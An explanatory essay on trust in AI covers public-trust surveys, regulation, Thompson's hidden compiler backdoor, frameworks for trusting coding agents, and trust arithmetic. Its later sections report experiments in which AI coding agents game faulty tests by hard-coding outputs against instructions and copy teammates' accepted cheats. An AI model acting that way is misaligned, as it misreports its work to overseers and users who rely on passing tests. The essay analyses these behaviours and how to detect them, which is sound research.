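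Explaining AI to the public, on the other hand, could reduce trust, since it implies that individuals must judge for themselves whether a system is safe. Knowles and Richards report no experiment on this, and the claim seems too strong in the case of the bank. A customer who learns why the assistant quoted a fee of 1% can dispute the figure, and is unlikely to conclude that the regulator has stopped working. The argument is more convincing for a technical account of how the model calculates its next word, which would not help the customer dispute anything.

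This institutional trust resembles what Manzini and colleagues call confidence, and it has the same weakness. If a regulator publicised a few penalties but missed most violations, the public would find it hard to tell this from good enforcement. Public trust in regulators therefore needs calibrating, as trust in an assistant does, for instance through published figures on how many faults the auditors missed.

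### Separate questions about products, companies and governments

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, which the accountancy firm KPMG partly funded. They found that 46% of respondents were willing to trust AI systems. More people believed in the systems' technical ability (65%) than in their safe and ethical use (52%), and more were willing to trust AI in healthcare (52%) than in personnel management (42%).

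A separate question asked how much confidence people had in various organisations to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. Universities and healthcare institutions came first, with at least moderate confidence from 78% or more. The results for the others, in per cent, were:

| | Advanced economies: at least moderate | Advanced economies: high | Emerging economies: at least moderate | Emerging economies: high |
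|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big technology companies | 64 | 30 | 84 | 55 |
| Commercial organisations, such as banks | 60 | 23 | 75 | 39 |
| National government | 58 | 26 | 65 | 39 |

How these figures compare with trust in AI systems depends on how much confidence counts as trust. In advanced economies, 39% were willing to trust AI systems. Big technology companies look far more trusted than AI systems if moderate confidence counts (64%), and less trusted if only high confidence does (30%). Even the order of banks and governments in advanced economies changes with the threshold. The survey therefore supports comparisons between organisations better than comparisons between organisations and AI.

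The Collective Intelligence Project, which runs regular international surveys on AI, found a clearer gap. Its *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 55% of people trust AI chatbots and only about 34% trust AI companies. But according to its *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, people were asked whether chatbots act in their best interests and whether companies do what is right. Someone might think that a company serves its customers well but treats artists or its own workers badly. Part of the gap may therefore come from asking about different facets of trust, and part from people trusting the chatbot more than its maker. The question about elected officials was closer in wording to the one about chatbots. In one round, 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to, according to the newsletter Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more*.

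Trust in government to regulate AI also depends on which government is meant. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites, a median of 53% across 25 countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans most trusted independent experts from outside both government and the AI industry to regulate it.

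The survey by Gillespie and colleagues also provides some support for Knowles and Richards. In its statistical model, belief in adequate laws and confidence in organisations together had the strongest association with trust in AI (0.62, against 0.23 for expected benefits and 0.11 for knowledge of AI). However, the survey cannot show which causes which, because people who already like AI may assume that the law is adequate. Many respondents must have made some such assumption, since 43% considered current safeguards adequate while 83% knew of no law or policy on AI in their country.

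Another result fits poorly with a theory that relies on auditors. When asked what would make them more willing to trust an AI system, 74% of respondents chose assurance by an independent third party, the lowest figure for any safeguard on the list. The highest was 86%, for the right to keep one's data out of the system. But the question included nothing about whether the third party could punish anyone, a power Knowles and Richards consider essential.

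### Laws that regulate the system

Balayn and colleagues criticise lawmakers for concentrating on what AI systems can do and expecting better systems to earn people's trust. Their main example is the European Union's AI Act, which they say aims at trust without considering who needs to trust or rely on whom. They were citing the European Commission's 2021 proposal. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 goes further by placing duties on developers of general-purpose models and on organisations that deploy high-risk systems, so the criticism is partly out of date.

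A good law may improve AI systems without increasing people's trust in them if most people don't know of any law on AI. That need not count as failure, since the bank's customer would still get the right fee. A law that reassured people without improving anything would be much worse. Lawmakers would therefore do better to aim for trustworthy systems, even if greater trust doesn't follow.

The interviews also suggest that a law requiring tests of only the finished system would not be enough. Such tests could show that the assistant misstates fees on older loans, but not that each of the three companies had relied on another to check for this error, so the same fault might return in the next version. A law can make one of the companies responsible for that check. It can also protect employees who report problems, some of whom told Balayn and colleagues that they feared retaliation, and require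 audits of companies' claims about their own trustworthiness.

The Act already requires a company like A to give up-to-date documentation to businesses that build on its model. An assistant that only answers questions about fees is probably not a high-risk system under the Act, though software that scores loan applications is. If it is not, company B's duty to tell the bank about a change to the model would depend largely on their contract.

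## Agents that rely on other agents' work

A bank that has seen company B's test results still relies on the software that company B used to build and test the assistant. Other people wrote that software, using yet more software. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains why this matters even to someone who can read every line of a program. The problem also arises with AI agents, which increasingly work in teams where one agent builds on what another has written. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an increase in interactions between agents as imminent.

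### A bug that leaves no trace

Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions that a computer can run. Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how to hide a bug in a compiler:

1. Change the compiler so that whenever it translates Unix's login program, it adds code that accepts a secret password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code will notice this change.
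2. Make a second change, so that whenever the compiler translates a new version of the compiler, it adds both changes to the result.
3. Translate the altered source code once, install the result as the official compiler, and delete both changes from the source code.

Programmers use the old compiler to produce each new one, so every later version contains both changes. Anyone who knows the password can log in as any user, although neither change appears in the source code of the compiler or the login program.

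Thompson's moral was that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". Taken literally, this rules out trusting almost any program, and the lecture's subtitle suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. A narrower, more useful conclusion is that reading a program's source code cannot show that the program is trustworthy unless the tools used to build it are trustworthy too.

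David A. Wheeler later described a countermeasure in his PhD dissertation. The tester translates the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to translate the same source code again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler. If the two differ, one of the tools is faulty. The check fails if the second compiler contains the same hidden bug, so it depends on the two compilers being independent.

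### A framework for teams of software agents

*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies Thompson's point to AI agents that write software. In its example, ChatGPT plans a product, Claude turns the plan into requirements, Claude Code designs the software, GitHub Copilot writes it, and two more agents review and test it. A mistaken assumption does little harm while the agents are discussing the design, but much more once Copilot has written code that depends on it. The developer may approve the design once, never reread it, and still rely on it every time the program runs.

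Nobody has hidden anything in this case, and a person could read the design. But people use agents partly to avoid that work.

The framework covers who relies on whom, how, and what must be true for the reliance to be justified. It distinguishes three scenarios: a developer relies on an agent, one agent relies on another, or an organisation or its systems rely on what agents do. Two axes describe the form of the reliance.

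- *Autonomy* separates assistive trust, where a person decides whether to use the agent's output, from delegated trust, where the agent acts with little human control, for instance by changing the code itself.
- *Persistence* separates process trust, which covers repeated rounds of writing, testing and revising, from propagated trust, which covers products that outlast the interaction and that others build on.

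Finally, the framework lists five properties for which the trustor may need evidence:

- Functional adequacy: the output does what the task requires.
- Contextual groundedness: it fits the project's existing code, tools and constraints.
- Verifiability: someone can check, test or explain it.
- Stability: the agent behaves consistently in similar conditions.
- Failure impact: how serious its failures are, and how easily people can detect them and recover.

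Two axes with two values each should give four combinations, such as trust that is both delegated and propagated. Pranav V and colleagues instead treat the four values as the configurations, and their worked example assigns only one to each relationship. But if a bank keeps using code that an agent added without review, its trust is both delegated and propagated, and it needs evidence suited to both.

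### The same patch, with and without a reviewer

The framework gives the example of a patch, a small change to existing code, that makes a failing test pass. Suppose an agent writes one for the program that looks up the bank's fees. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, the main questions are whether it is correct and whether it fits the surrounding code. If the agent adds the same patch without review, nobody will notice a subtle mistake until the program goes wrong. Failure impact then matters most, though correctness still matters. Stability matters too, because the same agent will make the next such decision unsupervised.

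A test of correctness is not enough, because the harm from a mistake also depends on how quickly the bank notices and reverses it. Suppose the patch mistakenly overcharges 50 customers a day by 100 euros each. A bank that notices within a day and can restore the old version has to refund 5,000 euros, while one that takes 30 days to notice has to refund 150,000, even though the agent, its patch and its score on any test of programming skill are the same.

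For an unreviewed patch, the bank therefore needs a log of the agent's actions, a way to detect unusual fees quickly, and a tested method of undoing the change. It also needs to run the agent several times on the same problem, because checking one patch carefully reveals little about the next unless the bank knows how consistent the agent's patches are. Pranav V and colleagues point out that SWE-bench, a widely used test of whether agents can fix real software, records whether an agent resolves an issue once but not whether three attempts would produce the same patch.

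A developer who reads every patch needs less of this evidence. Pranav V and colleagues assume that this developer will catch a patch that is wrong or doesn't fit. The bank could test that assumption by planting mistakes, as it would to test an automated monitor.

The framework is conceptual, and Pranav V and colleagues say that it makes no empirical claim. Nobody has tested whether the five properties are sufficient or whether developers who use the framework make better decisions. The patch example supports a more modest point, that people cannot tell which evidence they need from a list of an agent's good qualities unless they also specify what will happen to the agent's output.

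Pranav V and colleagues also propose that each agent attach a record to the work it passes on, listing what it checked and what it could not. For example, a design might come with a note that nobody has confirmed the version of one component. The receiving agent would know what still needed checking, but it would have to decide how much to trust the note.

### How trust shrinks along a chain

Marsh's agents judge a partner mainly from their own experience, an approach that does not help an agent that knows a source only through someone else's recommendation. Jøsang's *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* includes a rule for this case as part of a system called subjective logic.

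An *opinion* about a statement has three main parts, which add up to 1: belief (*b*), disbelief (*d*) and uncertainty (*u*). Uncertainty separates someone who has watched a program succeed in 500 of 1,000 trials from someone who has never seen it run. Both might put its chance of success at 50%, but only the second has no evidence. Jøsang calculates all three from experience. For someone who has seen *n* trials, of which *r* succeeded and *s* failed, the formulas are

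*b* = *r* / (*n* + 2)

*d* = *s* / (*n* + 2)

*u* = 2 / (*n* + 2)

An opinion of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) therefore corresponds to 16 successes and 2 failures. A fourth number, the base rate, is the probability one would assume without any evidence. If it is 0.5, half of the uncertainty counts towards the expected probability, which here is 0.8 + 0.05, or 85%.

Suppose agent A needs a fee calculator, X, that only agent B has tested. A's opinion that B is knowledgeable and truthful is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). B's opinion that X is correct is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), which corresponds to 36 successes and 2 failures. To form its own opinion of X, A discounts B's opinion as follows:

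- belief: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- disbelief: 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04
- uncertainty: 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24

A's opinion of X is (0.72, 0.04, 0.24). The expected probability that X is correct falls from 92.5% for B to 84% for A. A is about as uncertain as if it had tested X six times itself, although B's opinion is based on 38 tests. If another agent trusts A as much as A trusts B, that agent's opinion of X will be (0.576, 0.032, 0.392). Each recommendation weakens the evidence, which is sensible because each adviser could be wrong.

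### When the discounting rule fails

The rule converts A's disbelief in B into uncertainty about X, as though an untrustworthy adviser knew nothing. Jøsang acknowledges that other interpretations are possible. This interpretation fits an incompetent adviser better than a dishonest one. If A is certain that B always states the opposite of the truth, A's opinion of B is (0, 1, 0), and the rule leaves A completely uncertain about X, even though A could learn the truth by reversing whatever B says.

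*Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) discusses a rival rule that would give (0.72, 0.14, 0.14) in the example, because it turns part of A's distrust of B into disbelief in X. The paper also criticises this rule, under which A would have to reject X completely whenever B did, however little A trusted B. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) still gives Jøsang's version. Choosing between such rules is a modelling decision that the arithmetic cannot justify.

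A's opinion must also be about how well B advises on this subject. B may write excellent code but judge other agents' code poorly, in which case B's record as a programmer is the wrong evidence to put into the formula.

The opinions in a chain must also be independent. For example, Jøsang does not allow the same adviser to appear twice. Independence matters even more when A combines several recommendations. Suppose A derives the opinion (0.72, 0.04, 0.24) from each of two advisers. Jøsang's rule for combining independent opinions reduces A's uncertainty from 0.24 to about 0.14. If the advisers are two copies of one model that read the same test results, the second adds no evidence, and A's uncertainty should stay at 0.24.

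*PaTAS* (2025), which applies subjective logic to neural networks, describes different ways of combining opinions for independent and for correlated sources. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the sources are independent, which can be difficult to determine with AI agents because two products with different names may run on the same foundation model.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

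Suppose three agents work on a change to the bank's software, one after another. Each does its step correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three succeed in 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, of cases, so about 143 of every 1,000 changes contain a mistake.

| Reviewer | Mistakes caught | Faulty changes left undetected, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 143 |
| Shares the authors' blind spots | 20% | 114 (about 11%) |
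| Has different blind spots | 80% | 29 (about 3%) |

A second reviewer who also caught 80%, independently of the first, would reduce the 29 to about 6, but one who missed exactly the same mistakes would leave all 29. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this argument about AI reviewers from the same family as the AI author. It adds that a reviewer without a separate specification can only compare the code with itself. A reviewer of the bank's fee program should therefore have the loan terms as well as the code.

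Shared errors do harm when the reviewer is wrong in the same places as the authors. They do no harm among the three authors. If all three always failed on the same changes, 95% of changes would be correct instead of 86%.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Those models are now old, but if the pattern has continued, better models will not necessarily be better at reviewing each other's work.

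Having a different model review the work can still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two separate reviews by that model found 43% of the errors, while one review by it and one by another company's model found 57%. But two reviews by the other model did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from the other model's greater ability rather than its independence. Song used a program to match the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and did not check the matches by hand.

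Catch rates vary so much between tasks that the 80% and 20% in the table are only illustrations. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test in which 12 current models reviewed hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. A reviewer that rejected 59% of correct work would send back about 500 of the 857 good changes in the example, and a busy team might soon ignore it.

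### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up faults from one another while they work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which here means passing an automated check by cheating on the task. The experiments used six commercial models and about 20,000 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. In the bank's case, the test might require a fee of 10 euros on a loan whose contract sets the fee at 40. An honest agent writes a correct program that fails the test, or stops and reports the fault. A cheating agent adds code that returns 10 for that loan, which the instructions explicitly forbade.

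In most of the experiments with teams, agents could read a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. These are the results for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, from several experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
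| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of a teammate's example, because the team instructions also included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. An experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record gives a fairer comparison. The share of agents that cheated rose from 44% with no accepted cheats to 96% with one. For GPT-4.1, the same change raised the share from 9% to 86%, and for gpt-5.6-terra the share rose from 17% to 58%.

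Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, or they may just learn from it a method that passes. In the audit experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did so when an added line said that an audit had reversed the decision. The cheat was the same in both cases, which supports the first explanation. The 34% of agents that cheated after a rejection support the second. The reviewer in that experiment approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so it was far better than the 80% reviewer in the earlier calculation. But the cheats it rejected stayed in the record, where other agents could copy them.

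In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that cheating passes between agents through code, shared memory and written plans. In their experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. This does not show that one company's models are generally safer, because an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

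### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds where the honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% at the end where planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

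The gap between 44% and 2% is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments with the shared record, because the planted cheater was the only cheating neighbour Vaid assigned at random. Agents in the same part of a network may have had other influences in common. For example, some agents cheated after seeing only honest teammates, who failed the test. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread of cheating was not inevitable.

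Vaid's experiments show that a model's behaviour can change greatly depending on what its teammates have done, even when the model and the rule against cheating stay the same. They do not measure how often cheating starts in ordinary work, where honest solutions can usually pass, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

### Why nobody can certify an agent in isolation

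Suppose the bank tests an agent alone and finds that it cheats on 7% of problems with a faulty test. The bank then runs three copies one after another, each able to see earlier submissions. If the copies behaved independently, all three would cheat on about 0.03% of these problems (0.07 × 0.07 × 0.07). If an agent that sees an accepted cheat cheats 94% of the time, all three would cheat on about 6% (0.07 × 0.94 × 0.94), or about 180 times as many. This is only an illustration, because the calculation combines results from different experiments. The bank would also have fewer honest agents that might have reported the first cheat.

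The discounting rule has the same weakness. It treats A's opinion of B as fixed, but B's behavior may depend on whose work B has just read. An opinion based on 18 observations of B working alone could be badly wrong once B joins a team.

In the terms of Jacovi and colleagues, following a rule when working alone and following it after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted are different contracts. An evaluation of a single agent tests only the first, so Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see other agents' graded work. Claude Opus 5.5's results suggest that some agents can pass such a test, so trustworthiness in a team is measurable. But the result applies only to the conditions tested. A bank that replaces one agent, adds a shared memory or changes how it accepts work may alter how the other agents behave.

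The bank could instead test the whole team it plans to use, by planting a cheat and counting how many agents copy it, and repeat the test whenever it changes the team. It also needs to test how it accepts work. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest agent warned its teammates about the faulty test. After the warning, 20% cheated when the record had no labels, but 82% did when the system had already accepted the cheat. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings reach the team before the code is accepted. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid has not tested this.
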